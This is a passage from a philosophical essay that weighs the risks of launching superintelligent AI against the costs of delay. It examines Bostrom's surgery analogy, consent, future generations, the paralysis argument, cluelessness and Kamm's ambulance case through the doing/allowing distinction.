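| 10% | No delay | 8 months | 9.4 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 2 years |

Bostrom's paper prints 14.3 years in place of the 31, an error that a reader found by recalculating the results.

In this model, long delays make sense only when the risk is very high and research reduces it slowly. Under its formula, the risk at which people should stop waiting depends on the pace of research, not on the starting risk. If research halves the risk every year, they should wait until it falls to about 3%. If research cuts it by only 1% a year, they should launch once it falls to 69%, because too many of them would die before the system became much safer.

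Bostrom then refines the model. If people care 3% less about each later year, the delay in the example rises from eight months to 2.6 years. If life after the launch would also be twice as good, there should be no delay. If extra years also matter less to people the more they have, the delay is about 13 months. Giving priority to the worst off would shorten delays, since people who are old, ill or poor have less to lose and less time to wait.

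Bostrom also expects researchers to learn most about safety once they have the finished system. His slogan is therefore "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means developing the system quickly and then pausing for some months or a few years before deploying it widely. On this view, if a treaty halted training long before the system was finished, the pause would come at a less useful time. He adds that a badly run pause could push the work towards less careful developers or armies, or become a permanent ban. But he says his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy.

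Bostrom arrives at short delays by assuming that people will go on dying at today's rate until the launch. He accepts that an effective treatment for ageing, developed without superintelligence, could justify waiting much longer, perhaps 50 years. A reader complained that he models the speed of safety research in detail but never estimates how likely such a treatment is. The criticism is fair because the heart patient's decision also depends on whether a safer drug will soon be available.

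### What makes surgery permissible

A surgeon whose patient dies on the operating table has done something to the patient, even though heart disease would have killed him later. Bostrom's comparison therefore treats a failed launch as harm that the developers do rather than allow, and suggests that they could still be justified in taking the risk.

Surgery is justified because the patient agrees to it and because the patient both runs the risk and stands to gain. Neither is true of driving over the man in Rescue. A surgeon who operates on a competent patient against his will wrongs him, even if the operation succeeds. A surgeon who cuts up one healthy person to save five others with his organs is in the same position as the driver of the jeep. Quinn's defence of the constraint against doing harm fits these verdicts well, because a patient who consents to surgery is exercising his say over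 his own body.

Most people now alive stand to gain from a successful launch, but not equally. Suppose it would add 20 years to everyone's life. An 80-year-old with eight years left would raise her life expectancy by accepting any risk below 71%, while a 20-year-old with sixty years left should accept no more than 25%. The benefits might also go to only a few people. One reader imagined that only the world's 3,000 or so billionaires would get longer lives. The average person's life expectancy would then rise by about four hours, which would justify a risk of roughly 1 in 80,000.

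Consent is a bigger problem, because nobody has asked the people who would bear the risk. Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, objects that Bostrom says nothing about it. He thinks developers should have the consent of a solid majority of the world's population, and doubts that they would get it. He suspects that most people would refuse even a 1% risk of dying in an AI apocalypse in 2030 in exchange for the chance to live to 1,000. This is a guess, as is any claim that most people would accept the risk.

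Even a majority vote wouldn't give the consent a surgeon needs, since nine patients can't consent to an operation on a tenth. It would be more like a democracy's decision to go to war, which also endangers people who voted against it. When a patient is unconscious, doctors may go by what he would have wanted, but that requires them to know what he cares about. Jan Kulveit, another critic, points out that besides long and pleasant lives for themselves, people want their children to be happy and the world not to end.

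Bostrom replied that working out the trade-offs can help a patient decide without taking the decision away from him. He also thinks people's concern for their children, which favours waiting, roughly balances their concern for their parents, which favours speed. The first reply is reasonable, although it leaves open who may decide to launch. The second doesn't address the wish that humanity should continue, which an old person without family may share.

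Another critic noticed that Bostrom allows the risk in his model to stand for the share of people who die. A launch that was certain to kill 97% of humanity and give the other 3% another 1,400 years would then score the same as a 97% chance of killing everyone. Most people would find the certain killing monstrous, partly because it sacrifices some people for others, as in Rescue, whereas in the original gamble everyone lives or dies together.

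Bostrom answered that there may be reasons to distinguish going out and killing people at random from "allowing technological progress to continue". This seems to appeal to the distinction between doing and allowing harm, but it fits poorly with his comparison to surgery, because surgeons perform operations rather than allow them to continue. His phrase describes a government that leaves developers alone much better than it describes the developers.

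### Patients who have not been born

Bostrom deliberately leaves out future generations. He takes what he calls a person-affecting perspective, which considers only the interests of people who already exist. He postpones the impersonal analysis, which would also count everyone who might be born later, and has said he may never do it. He also said he wouldn't defend the narrower perspective as correct, all things considered.

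Häggström calls this a "deniability clause". He worries that policymakers will act on the conclusion while Bostrom can still say he never recommended it. Bostrom conceded to another critic that people may well quote the paper carelessly. But philosophers often work out what one part of morality implies, and this is fine as long as nobody treats that part as all of morality.

Someone who will be born in 2126 can't consent and isn't ill, so neither justification for surgery applies to her. She might well benefit from superintelligence, but she would get the same cures whether it was launched in 2030 or 2060, and the later launch would probably be safer. A parent may agree to a dangerous operation on a sick child for the child's own sake, but not on a healthy child to cure her grandfather. When developers hurry to save people who are old now, and so put later generations in more danger, they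 are doing something closer to operating on the healthy child.

Several of the model's inputs no longer apply to her. She doesn't have 40 years of remaining life to lose, and she can't die of heart disease during a delay. The impatience of people alive today for their own later years is no reason to discount hers. It still matters how risky the launch is, how fast research reduces the risk, and how good life would be afterwards.

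Waiting can still endanger later generations if a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic might end humanity in the meantime. Suppose the chance of this is 1 in 1,000 each year, and a successful launch would remove it. In the example with a 20% starting risk, that figure would replace the 1 in 40 who die each year, and the aim would be to give humanity the best chance of surviving both the wait and the launch. The best delay would then be 29 years instead of eight months, and the risk at launch would be just under 1% instead of 19%.

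In *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, Binder (2021) weighs the risk of launching AGI against the dangers of waiting, much as Bostrom does. He was surprised by how easily a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and he warns that selfish people who value their own survival should accept more risk. His result supports eventually building AGI, but only at much lower risks than those acceptable in Bostrom's simple model.

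People now alive could also choose to wait for the sake of later generations, and a fairly modest concern for those generations removes most of the reason to hurry. One reader recalculated Bostrom's results assuming that people would give up 10% of their life expectancy for this purpose. In the 20% example, the delay grew from eight months to 11 years, and they could still expect to live about another 1,000 years.

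If a failed launch killed everyone, most later people would never be born, and it is debatable whether that would harm them. But a launch could fail without causing extinction. Another reader objected that the model leaves out a future in which a few powerful people use AI to keep everyone else in servitude forever. Bostrom's patient either recovers or dies, whereas people born into that future would suffer because of a launch that happened before they were born.

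### Barnett on the cost of delay

Matthew Barnett, who favours faster AI development, thinks this debate should give much more weight to people now alive than it usually does. In *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, Barnett (2026) expects AI to bring billions of them better medicine and much greater prosperity. He observes that hardly anyone asks him to justify his views on other subjects by their effects over the next billions of years.

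Barnett has also written that if a pause set medicine back by ten years, around a billion people could die early. That figure looks too high. About 170,000 people die each day from all causes, or about 620 million in ten years, so even a system that cured everything on its first day would save no more than that. But even if AI would prevent only a tenth of those deaths, a ten-year pause would still mean about 60 million people die who would otherwise have been saved.

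Barnett's outlook is broadly consequentialist, and he says he doesn't find the distinction between acts and omissions compelling, especially in this context, so it doesn't trouble him that developers might do harm by building, whereas a pause might only allow it. He can therefore compare the deaths on each side directly. If a pause resulted in 60 million deaths, it would have to lower the chance of an AI catastrophe that killed eight billion people by 0.75 percentage points to save as many lives as were lost. On the illustrative 10-to-1 scale, a developer deciding whether to pause would need a reduction of only 0.075 points.

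Rejecting the asymmetry raises the bar for a pause tenfold, but the bar is still quite low. Someone who thinks that ten years of research would cut the risk from 10% to 5% should favour the pause whether or not they accept the asymmetry, even if they count only people already born. Barnett's better reply is that the extra time might not be well spent. He doubts that a slower timetable would reliably produce better AI systems, and he fears that governments would need intrusive powers to enforce it. These objections concern what a pause would achieve, and they would matter just as much to someone who accepts the asymmetry.

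### Roulette or surgery

Two readers of Bostrom's paper disagreed about whether a pause would harm people or only withhold a benefit from them. The first said that delaying medical progress would do "grave harm" to billions of people. The second called the delay a forgone benefit, arguing that people sue the factory whose fumes gave them cancer, but not the scientist who retired a year before she would have discovered the cure. The first replied that anyone who stopped the cure from being developed would have harmed him if he then died. The two could agree about everything that would happen and still disagree about whether it was harm, because they use different baselines. The first compares a pause with a world in which developers carry on, and the second compares it with the world as it is.

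The choice between roulette and surgery is also largely a dispute about the baseline. In the roulette comparison, the baseline is the life people have now, which a launch might take from them, while in the surgery comparison it is the death that awaits them, which a launch might prevent. Surgery is a fair comparison for any one person, though most people are much further from death than the heart patient. It fits humanity as a whole less well, because new people replace those who die. One critic observed that the same reasoning would have led every earlier generation to risk humanity's future for any slim chance of immortality. Bostrom can reply that humanity is in danger too, from war and from new technologies other than AI. But humanity would resemble the patient only if it were likely to die out soon without a launch, and his figure of 40 years is the life expectancy of a person, not of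 a species.

One way to set the baseline is Kamm's test of what would have happened if the agent had not intervened. If a developer doesn't build, people live out their ordinary lives. A fatal launch would take decades of life from them, and the developer would be doing that harm to them whether building is more like risky surgery or Russian roulette. For a government, however, not intervening may mean letting developers build, which would make a ban the intervention. Kamm's test therefore gives each agent its own baseline, and doesn't settle which one the public should use to compare building with pausing.

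The choice of baseline can change people's decisions even when nothing else changes. In Kahneman and Tversky's disease experiment, most people gambled when the researchers described the outcomes as deaths, but not when they described them as lives saved. If people think about AI in the same way, comparing it to surgery, which starts from certain death, should make them more willing to gamble, and comparing it to Russian roulette should make them more cautious. But the outcomes in the experiment were identical under both descriptions, whereas a heart patient and a healthy man with a revolver have different prospects, so someone can have good reasons to prefer one comparison to the other.

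People's moral judgement of an act also influences whether they classify it as doing or allowing, according to experiments by Cushman and colleagues (2008) described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Rodríguez-Arias and colleagues (2020) reported a similar effect for end-of-life decisions. So when Andreessen calls slowing AI down a form of murder, he may have decided that it is wrong before deciding that it is killing. His opponents may do the same when they say that developers are gambling with other people's lives. Cushman and colleagues don't think their finding discredits the distinction between doing and allowing, since moral judgement also affects what people say about causes and intentions.

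Kamm's case of the poisonous snakes suggests that a dislike of losses can't explain the whole asymmetry. She maintains that wording doesn't affect which acts really are doings, because the facts about non-intervention settle that. Colombo (2018) replies that this reassures only those who already accept Kamm's account of the distinction. But Colombo allows that our intuitions may be reliable in ordinary cases even if wording sways us in borderline ones. Colombo (2024) adds that the distinction is a less reliable guide when a case is unusual or its description leaves a lot out.

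Launching an AI that might kill everyone or let them live for centuries is a very unusual case, and nobody can yet describe it in much detail. An intuition that it resembles surgery or Russian roulette is therefore weak evidence about whether developers may go ahead. It is safer to ask who has agreed to the risk and whether the people who bear it are the ones who stand to gain.

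## The supermarket drive that changes who is born

Bostrom compares the deaths that a launch might cause with the deaths that a delay would fail to prevent, both of which can be roughly estimated. Most effects of building or pausing AI are impossible to predict, because either choice will change who meets whom, which children they have and what those children go on to do. Small everyday choices have such effects too, and MacAskill and Mogensen argue from this that anyone who accepts both the doing/allowing asymmetry and the harm/benefit asymmetry ought to do as little as possible. At first sight this helps the case for pausing, since a developer that stops seems closer to doing nothing than one that builds.

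### How a short drive changes who exists

Suppose you drive to the supermarket. Your car delays a few people at a junction, and they delay others. Some of these people were going to conceive a child that day. A typical ejaculation contains about 200 million sperm, and a delay of a few milliseconds is likely to change which one fertilises the egg. A child is then born who would not have existed if you had stayed at home.

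In a footnote, MacAskill and Mogensen estimate that an action has probably altered a conception if it affects 700,000 days, counting one day for each person whose day it changes. That figure looks much too high given their assumption that people have one child each on average. They also say there that changing the whole of one person's life would alter one conception on average. A life of 70 years contains about 25,600 days, so 700,000 days would contain about 27 conceptions. A lower figure strengthens the argument, because a drive then needs to affect far fewer people. The people you delay today will also do things at slightly different times tomorrow, which adds to the number of days affected.

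The new people will affect others in turn. An American motorist has three or four accidents in a lifetime, and about three in every thousand accidents are fatal. So roughly one in a hundred of the drivers who exist because of your trip will be in a fatal crash. Some of the people killed would have lived long lives if you had stayed at home, while other people will survive because the driver who would have killed them was never born. Over generations, thousands or even millions of deaths and rescues may trace back to your trip.

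You can't predict any particular one of these deaths, but you can be fairly sure there will be some. If you drive, you help to bring them about. If you stay home, different people will exist and some of them will die in crashes too, but you will only have allowed those deaths.

### The Dice of Fortuna

MacAskill and Mogensen use the Dice of Fortuna to show why the drive's remote effects still matter, even though it should prevent about as many deaths as it causes. A sealed box contains two enchanted dice, and you don't know how many sides they have or what numbers are on them. Shaking the box saves a life if the total is below average and kills someone if it is average or higher. You get $1 for shaking it. On standard non-consequentialist views, you should not shake the box.

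Suppose that saving a life counts 1 in favour of an act and killing someone counts 3 against it. Two ordinary dice would come up average or higher 58% of the time, but nobody knows what is on these dice, so we can treat the odds as even. Rolling then scores ½ × 1 − ½ × 3 = −1, and leaving the dice alone scores 0. The dollar doesn't make up the difference. Rolling would score at least as well as not rolling only if the chance of saving a life were at least 75%. A weight of 3 is too low to rule out driving the jeep in Rescue, where saving five lives would outweigh killing one person. With a weight of 6, which is high enough to rule that out, rolling scores −2.5.

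The calculation follows Seth Lazar's method, which ranks outcomes by how strongly moral reasons favour them and weights each one by its probability. An outcome's description includes everything that matters morally, such as who did the harm and whether anyone broke a promise, so the ranking differs from one based on how good the world would be. In Rescue, the outcome in which five people drown ranks above the one in which the driver saves them by crushing the man on the road. The ranking must also measure how far apart the outcomes are, because otherwise counting a killing three times as heavily as a rescue would make no sense. The agent chooses the act with the highest weighted total.

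If you drive and cause one unforeseeable event in the next century that is equally likely to be a death or a rescue, that event scores −1, like the dice. If you stay at home and allow such an event, a death counts 1 against and a rescue 1 in favour, so staying at home scores 0.

This assumes that a benefit you allow counts as much as one you provide. If providing a benefit also counted 3, driving would score 0 and the argument would fail. MacAskill and Mogensen reject that weighting using a case called Medicine. You can use the only vial of a drug to save one person, or let somebody else use it to save five. Obviously you should let the other person have it. But anyone who stops the jeep must give killing someone more than five times the weight of allowing a death. If benefits worked the same way, saving one person yourself would outweigh letting five be saved, and you should use the vial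 yourself.

The example of medicine also helps answer an objection. *Deontology, the Paralysis Argument and Altruistic Longtermism* suggests that the benefits of our actions might outnumber the harms by enough to make the actions permissible, even if doing harm is much worse than allowing it. Suppose there are ten equal benefits for every harm, and a harm you do counts three times as much as one you allow. Driving then scores 10 − 3 = 7, but staying at home scores 10 − 1 = 9, because other people will enjoy similar benefits if you don't go. According to the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary*, there is no moral upside to doing rather than allowing benefits. The critic would have to add that an act can be permissible without having the highest score, which many non-consequentialists believe.

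The same post compares driving with having a child, which also has countless unknown effects. It notes that most people who accept the harm/benefit asymmetry think having children is permissible, so they may not hold a very strong version of it. But MacAskill and Mogensen could welcome the comparison as another absurd result, since they don't want anyone to act on their argument. They mention that the most devout Jains regard sitting motionless until one starves as an ideal death, because it harms no living thing, and they take it as a sign that something is wrong with the asymmetries if they lead to the same ideal. The asymmetries would forbid even saving a child's life, because the unforeseeable effects of everything she and her descendants do would outweigh the good of the rescue. Sealing yourself in a bomb shelter in Utah wouldn't avoid the problem either, since you would have to travel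 there and stock it first.

### Effects that nobody could foresee

The philosopher James Lenman thinks we should ordinarily ignore effects that even an ideally conscientious person could not foresee. We usually treat remote effects this way. When a man steals some chocolate, nobody blames his grandfather, even though the theft would not have happened without the grandfather.

It is hard to say what counts as unforeseeable. We can't define it as a probability of harm below some fixed cut-off, because that would ignore how large the harm is. Unruh (2020), in *Doing and Allowing Harm to Future Generations*, adds that the word is ambiguous. You can foresee that somebody will die because of your drive, but not who, when or how. Suppose you could tip an unknown chemical into a well, knowing only that it will eventually leave a poisonous residue. You would have a strong reason not to, even though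 you couldn't say who would drink the water or what the poison would do to them.

Friederich (2025), in *Causation, Cluelessness, and the Long Term*, gives a different reason for ignoring the effects of the drive. He distinguishes causes that depend heavily on background conditions from causes that don't, a distinction he traces to the philosopher David Lewis. A switch turns on a lamp whatever the weather and whoever is in the room. Your drive leads to a death a century later only because an enormous number of other things happened exactly as they did. Singling out the drive as the cause is arbitrary, and if we were responsible for every such effect, we would all be responsible for nearly everything.

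This fits several of the cases well. The illusionist's machine in Mystery Box kills the woman in the front row whatever else happens, and the chemical poisons the well in any weather, so in both cases the agent is responsible. But it doesn't fit the Dice of Fortuna, where the total depends on tiny details of how you shake the box, yet you are still responsible if someone dies. Perhaps the relevant difference is that the dice kill nobody if you leave them alone, whereas people will die on the roads whether or not you drive.

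A blog post, *The Paralysis of Deontology?* (2021), reports a suggestion by David O'Brien that the constraint should cover only harms that people intend or use as a means. Shoppers would then not violate it by driving to the supermarket. But the driver in Rescue doesn't intend the man's death or use it as a means, so the constraint wouldn't forbid that drive either. Likewise, a developer that risked a catastrophe it didn't want would only have to show that the expected benefits outweighed the expected harms. Anyone who wants to hold developers to a higher standard needs another way to avoid paralysis.

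According to the post, our intuitions about constraints mostly depend on how vivid a harm is. We can picture the man on the road but not a stranger who will die in a crash in 2126. If vividness is the only difference between the two cases, the constraint is as doubtful for the man on the road as for the stranger.

### Whether sitting still is doing nothing

Bennett's account of doing and allowing casts doubt on the paralysis argument's assumption that if you sit still, you merely allow whatever follows. His test looks at the least informative fact about your behaviour that would complete an explanation of the harm. You did the harm if that fact rules out most of the ways you could have moved, and you allowed it if the fact leaves most of them open. If someone pushed a vehicle over a cliff, we have to say that he moved in a particular way to explain why it fell. If he only failed to stop it,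 we need only say that he didn't put a rock in its path, and he could have been doing almost anything else.

If you stay in your chair from now on, history will take a course it would not have taken if you had gone out. Sitting still also rules out nearly every other way of moving, so on Bennett's account you make that history happen, just as you would by driving, and staying at home would be no better than going to the shop.

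Keeping still can clearly count as doing harm. In Bennett's example Earthquake, you suffocate a woman by staying on her chest. You couldn't justify staying there even if it would save five other people.

MacAskill and Mogensen have two replies. One is that you can bring about a whole history without bringing about each event in it. Suppose three children will be born if you sit still. A third of the other things you could do lead to the births of only the first and second child, a third to only the second and third, and a third to only the first and third. Only sitting still leads to all three births, but each child would also have been born under two thirds of the alternatives. So on Bennett's account, you bring about the three births together but merely allow each one.

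The example is coherent, but it fits badly with the rest of their argument. They have just claimed that who is born depends on tiny differences in timing. If so, a child conceived in 2126 after you sat still would probably not have been born under most of the alternatives, so you would count as bringing about her birth after all.

Their other reply is better. It returns to Henry, who can stop the bomb from killing a man called Bill only by moving. Quinn adds that Henry is holding a net that will catch five falling people, but only if he keeps it still. It seems permissible for Henry to keep still, even if this takes great effort. Since it is normally impermissible to kill one person to save five, keeping still either isn't killing Bill or is morally much more like letting him die. Bennett's account therefore seems to misclassify at least some cases of keeping still.

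MacAskill and Mogensen admit that they don't know exactly what makes Earthquake different. An obvious candidate is that your own weight stops the woman from breathing, while nothing about Henry's body sets off the bomb. A person sitting quietly at home is more like Henry. But they suspect that even if stillness were the wrong prescription, the right one would be nearly as unattractive, such as giving in to every impulse and never making a plan. Unruh adds that showing that every option does harm would not help much, because one should then presumably choose the least harmful option, and identifying it could take over one's life.

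### Ann and the rock

A more promising objection is that nobody could complain beforehand that your drive made their prospects worse, because for anyone alive now or in the future, it is as easy to imagine the drive saving them as killing them. MacAskill and Mogensen reply that the same reasoning would allow a town to buy an ambulance that runs over pedestrians whenever this saves more patients. Unruh thinks this reply doesn't defeat the objection, and develops the objection with three cases about a woman called Ann on a motorway bridge.

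In Doing, Ann puts a rock on the rail, and it is very likely to fall onto the road. In Allowing, the rock is already there and she doesn't remove it. In Replacing, she swaps the rock for an identical one. The new rock is just as likely to fall, though probably at a different moment and so onto a different car. If it hits someone, Ann will have done harm, as she would in Doing. But in Doing she endangers motorists who were safe from falling rocks, while in Replacing they were already in danger and she doesn't increase it.

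Unruh thinks that driving to the supermarket is like Replacing. For any possible death in the future, your trip is as likely to prevent it as to cause it. She concludes that the reason against doing harm is much weaker here than usual, and not strong enough to keep you at home. This resembles Woollard's claim that a harm is easier to justify when the victim would have suffered it anyway, except that here the victim would have faced the same risk anyway, rather than the same harm. In a later article, *The Constraint Against Doing Harm and Long-Term Consequences* (2023), Unruh explores a stronger view, that when an act raises nobody's risk beforehand, the reason against doing harm is no stronger than the reason against allowing it. The 3 for a killing then falls to 1, so driving scores 0, the same as staying at home, and getting milk can be enough reason to go.

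Some readers may feel that Ann should not swap the rocks. Unruh suspects they think she should simply take the old one away. Another of Unruh's cases avoids this difficulty. An official is running an emergency vaccination, and some of the vials are contaminated and will cause the disease they are meant to prevent. There is no time to test them. A second store has the same vaccine with the same problem. Using it would save some paperwork, but different people would fall ill. It seems that the official may use the second store, even though this will almost certainly give the disease to someone who would otherwise have stayed healthy. That person may still be owed compensation. Unruh's explanation is that whether an act is permissible depends on the risks beforehand, while compensation depends on who was actually hurt.

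On her view, it also matters whom the Dice of Fortuna would kill. If the victim would otherwise have been in no danger, rolling is like putting a new rock on the rail. But suppose one of a hundred people in a room has swallowed a slow poison, and nobody knows who. A low roll cures that person, and a high roll poisons one of the others. If you don't roll, each person has a 1% chance of dying. If you do, there is an even chance that none of them will die or that two will, so each still has a 1% chance. On Unruh's view, the constraint then gives you little or no reason to refuse the dollar. Anyone who finds that shocking has reason to doubt her answer, but refusing wouldn't improve anyone's prospects, so it is hard to say for whose sake you would refuse.

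### Serving posterity

MacAskill and Mogensen prefer another response, which is to accept a very demanding duty to improve the long-run future. Their argument compares the near-term good of an act, such as getting the milk, with its unforeseeable harms over centuries. It has much less force against acts that aim to improve those centuries, such as work to prevent an engineered pandemic, because the good these acts could do also extends over the long run. They cite Bostrom's estimate that reducing the risk of an existential catastrophe by a millionth of a percentage point would have at least 100 times the value of a million lives.

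However, this permits only acts that serve future people, so that, as they put it, "your every motion must be at the service of posterity". You may drive to the shop if you need milk to keep working on pandemics, but not to make a milkshake. They don't think this objection is decisive, because consequentialists have to accept much the same thing. Non-consequentialists who accept it too could no longer object that consequentialism asks too much.

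*Deontology, the Paralysis Argument and Altruistic Longtermism* argues that it does not avoid the problem. Anything that makes a long human future more likely also makes suffering on an enormous scale more likely. If harm done counts three times as much as an equal benefit, making a long future more likely is permissible only if a very good future is more than three times as likely as an equally bad one. If harm counts ten times as much, the good future must be more than ten times as likely, and hardly anyone could be confident of that. The objection is strong against people who aim only to keep humanity going, but weaker against those who want the future to be better rather than longer. A reader of the post asked whether one could work on reducing the risk of vast suffering instead. That seems to meet the objection, since such work need not make a long future more likely.

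Friederich worries instead that attempts to improve the distant future often backfire. For example, cutting stocks of nuclear weapons might make a first strike more tempting, and drawing attention to a neglected danger might prompt someone to exploit it. His AI example is a developer that tries to stay ahead of less careful rivals, which might lead people to build artificial general intelligence before they have agreed on how to prevent a catastrophe. A pause could also backfire if it shifts the work to less careful developers.

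A duty to posterity therefore doesn't settle whether to build or pause. Both sides say they are acting for the sake of the future, and each thinks the other's plan would backfire. Unruh avoids paralysis with a much less demanding view. She thinks we have a limited obligation to set up institutions that reduce future harm, and that we may drive to the supermarket just because we want milk.

### Building and pausing both change who exists

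Suppose an AI product slightly changes every day for 100 million people. Even if it takes 700,000 affected days to alter one conception, the product alters about 140 conceptions a day, or about 52,000 a year. With the lower figure of 25,600 days, it alters about 3,900 a day.

Withholding the product changes who is born just as much. People who would have asked a chatbot how to fix a tap will ring a neighbour or a plumber instead. An international ban would also move engineers to new jobs in new cities, leave chip factories idle and require inspectors to travel. A few generations after a pause, almost everyone alive will probably be someone who would not have existed if developers had kept building.

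So a supporter of pausing can't argue that building interferes with the future in unforeseeable ways while pausing does not. A pause is also something people do, and it would bring about deaths and rescues that would not otherwise have happened. If the paralysis argument worked, it would count equally against drafting the treaty and training the model.

A company that stops building frontier AI is not clearly closer to doing nothing than one that continues, because its staff will take other jobs, move house and sit in traffic, and its money will go somewhere else. Staff who acted on the paralysis argument would have to worry as much about their new jobs as about their old ones.

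Unruh's answer applies to both launching and pausing. Changing who is born does not by itself make any future person more likely to be harmed after a launch than after a pause, so neither choice needs justifying on that ground. It matters whether one choice makes some kinds of harm more likely than the other.

### Whether AI risk has a direction

Philosophers call the inability to predict important consequences cluelessness, and Greaves, in *Cluelessness*, distinguishes a simple kind from a complex kind. Helping an old lady across the road is a case of the simple kind. It might lead to a murderous dictator in the 22nd century, but for every story in which helping her has this result, there is an exact and equally plausible counterpart in which not helping her does. We should therefore give the two stories the same probability, and they cancel out when we decide what to do.

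The effects cancel only in expectation. If an act has 10,000 independent effects, each equally likely to make the world one unit better or one unit worse, the total will typically be about 80 units from zero. But nobody can tell beforehand whether the total will be positive or negative, so it is no reason for or against the act.

Lenman objects to assigning equal probabilities out of ignorance, because the answer can depend on how one divides up the possibilities. If someone is about to take a book of unknown colour from a shelf, the chance that it is red might be one in two (red or not red) or one in ten (one of ten colours). Greaves replies that equal probabilities are still clearly right in some cases, such as the toss of a coin we know nothing about, and that the case of the old lady is one of them. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* (2019) argues that Greaves's distinction between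 simple and complex cases fails. If it does, non-consequentialists lose a convenient way of setting the drive's effects aside, because Unruh also assumes that those effects are equally likely to help or harm.

In complex cluelessness, there are reasons on both sides, and it is unclear how to weigh them. Greaves gives the example of charities that save children from malaria. Saving a child affects the size of the population, and there are serious arguments both that a larger population would be good and that it would be bad. Because these arguments are not symmetrical, we can't assume they cancel out just because we don't know how to weigh them.

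The risk of an AI catastrophe differs from the effects of the drive. A developer could train a very capable system and lose control of it, and there is no equally plausible scenario in which it loses control of the system without having trained it. A pause might lead to disaster in some other way, perhaps through a pandemic that AI would have stopped or a careless rival that carries on, but each of those possibilities has its own evidence for and against. For decisions of this kind, Greaves counts even an extremely unlikely effect as foreseeable if our choice changes its probability in a definite way. So a developer can't treat a 1% risk of catastrophe like the effects of a shopping trip merely because it is small or a long way off.

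People can still disagree about whether building frontier AI raises or lowers the overall risk. Someone who fears AI more than anything it might prevent thinks that building it adds a new danger, while someone who expects AI to protect us from pandemics and war thinks that building it replaces a larger danger with a smaller one.

A third person may say that she doesn't know which of them is right. If she has weighed the evidence and concluded that everyone's risk is the same either way, Unruh's view applies, and doing harm has no special weight against building. But if she can't weigh the evidence at all, she isn't entitled to say that the risks are equal.

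Suppose the developer thinks that each person has an 8% chance of dying early if development pauses, because of dangers that a pause would leave in place. She puts the chance if developers build at somewhere between 4% and 12%, and can't narrow it down. Suppose also that the deaths would be of the same kind. For every hundred people, pausing allows 8 deaths and scores −8. If a death she causes always counts three times as much as one she allows, building scores between −12 and −36. She should then pause, even though building might halve the number of deaths. But if the extra weight applies only when building raises people's risk, as Unruh's later article suggests, building scores −4 at the low end of the range, which is better than pausing, and −36 at the high end, which is much worse.

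Greaves sets out several rules for choosing when one's probabilities cover a range like this. A liberal rule permits any option unless some other option is better across the whole range, so it would permit both building and pausing. A restrictive rule permits an option only if no other option is better anywhere in the range, so it would permit neither. That would be a new kind of paralysis, since the developer has to do one or the other. The liberal rule avoids this problem, but it doesn't support the simple claim that building needs a much stronger justification than pausing.

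The person in doubt can, however, try to learn more. Research may well show whether a particular AI system is likely to escape its developer's control, or how much it would help against a pandemic, although no amount of research could show which of your trips to the supermarket will kill someone in 2126. Friederich notes that in complex cases more evidence can completely reverse one's judgement. If Ann can't tell whether the new rock is steadier than the old one, but could find out by testing it, she should do so before she makes the swap. How long she can spend testing depends on how likely the old rock is to fall in the meantime.

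## The ambulance that adds one risk while removing another

When Ann swaps one rock for an identical one, motorists are no safer. Developers of frontier AI usually promise to make everyone safer. They accept that their systems bring a new danger, but expect them to remove larger ones, such as pandemics. If they are right, it is unclear who could complain about being put at risk, or whether the extra moral weight of doing harm, rather than allowing it, still counts against building.

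### Brakes that save more lives

Frances Kamm invented a case that tests this. In the version MacAskill and Mogensen use, a community is considering buying an ambulance with an on-board AI and special brakes. If someone is in the way while the ambulance is hurrying to hospital, and running that person over would save a greater number of passengers, the AI makes it impossible to stop. All residents are equally likely to be out walking, and equally likely to need an ambulance. Suppose the community has 10,000 residents, and each year the AI saves five patients by killing one pedestrian. Each resident's yearly chance of dying then falls by 4 in 10,000. Yet buying the ambulance seems wrong, apparently for the same reason it seems wrong to drive over the man in Rescue.

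MacAskill and Mogensen think buying the ambulance is wrong, and not only because the community is getting a machine to do what no human driver may do. They think the purchase would still be wrong if the community wanted the ambulance for another reason, such as quicker journeys on ordinary days, or if the law required every vehicle to drive itself, so that the AI wasn't standing in for anybody.

Kamm (2016), in *The Trolley Problem and Aggression*, gives another example of a choice that would be in everyone's interest beforehand but still seems wrong. A runaway tram is heading for eight people. You can turn it towards one person, who will die, or onto an empty road, where it will block your only route to five other people in danger. Kamm thinks you should choose the empty road and let the five die. But if the fourteen people didn't know which position each of them would be in, they would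 all want you to turn the tram towards the one, because thirteen of them would live instead of nine.

Kamm thinks that whether a rescue may kill someone depends on how it kills them. In her view, you may turn a tram away from five people towards one, but you may not stop it with a bomb that also kills a bystander. The bomb is only a means of saving the five, whereas the tram's moving away from them is itself their being saved. She has since begun to rethink parts of this explanation, and suspects, for example, that doctors may use a harmless gas to save five patients even if it stirs up germs already in the building and these kill someone else. But an AI system that prevented a pandemic and later went out of control and killed people would look more like the bomb, since the developer would have introduced the thing that killed them.

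The Ambulance case may still make developers look worse than they are. Towns buy ordinary ambulances even though they sometimes skid into people. Suppose one skids into a pedestrian for every five patients it saves. The numbers are the same as for the special ambulance, but buying the ordinary one is much easier to defend, provided the town trains its drivers and looks after the tyres. This is because the ordinary driver tries to brake for everyone, whereas the special ambulance runs people over precisely when that helps its passengers. A developer that tries hard to keep control of a system but loses it is closer to the town with the ordinary ambulance.

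### Two kinds of cancer

Unruh thinks the risks people face beforehand are enough to explain what is wrong with the special ambulance. In her view, the constraint against doing harm concerns each particular harm, not the net result. She imagines a company whose products raise people's risk of one cancer and lower their risk of another, leaving their health no worse on balance. The company still gives people a cancer they would not have had, and making up for a harm does not undo it. Similarly, the special ambulance makes residents more likely to be run over, though it also makes them more likely to survive an emergency.

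One might object that a resident faces the same harm, death in a traffic accident, with or without the ambulance. Unruh replies that the ambulance only improves people's chances of surviving crashes and doesn't prevent any. She contrasts this case with a community whose ambulances regularly cause accidents. That community buys another ambulance but also pays for extra driver training. If the training prevents as many ambulance accidents as the new vehicle causes, nobody is more likely to be hit by an ambulance, and the constraint gives no reason against the purchase.

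On this view, a developer would be like the company if its system made pandemics less likely but might itself run out of control. The developer would expose people to a new danger, and the constraint would apply even if their total risk fell.

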